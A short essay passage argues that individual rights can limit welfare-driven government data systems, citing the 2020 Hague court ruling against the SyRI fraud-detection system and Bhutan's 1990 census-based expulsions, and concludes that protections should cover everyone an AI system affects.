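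Rights can also set limits that no gain in well-being overrides. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined personal data from different public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit fraud. The court ruled that the law behind it violated the right to respect for private life, partly because the system was not transparent enough for anyone to check. A system for finding lonely people would have a kinder purpose but might need equally intimate data.

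A right of this kind protects people only if a court can enforce it against the government, and Bhutan in 1990 was an absolute monarchy. Its government also used a census to take away people's citizenship before expelling them, so rights reserved for citizens would not have protected them. Limits on an AI system should therefore cover everyone it affects, including people missing from the register it uses.
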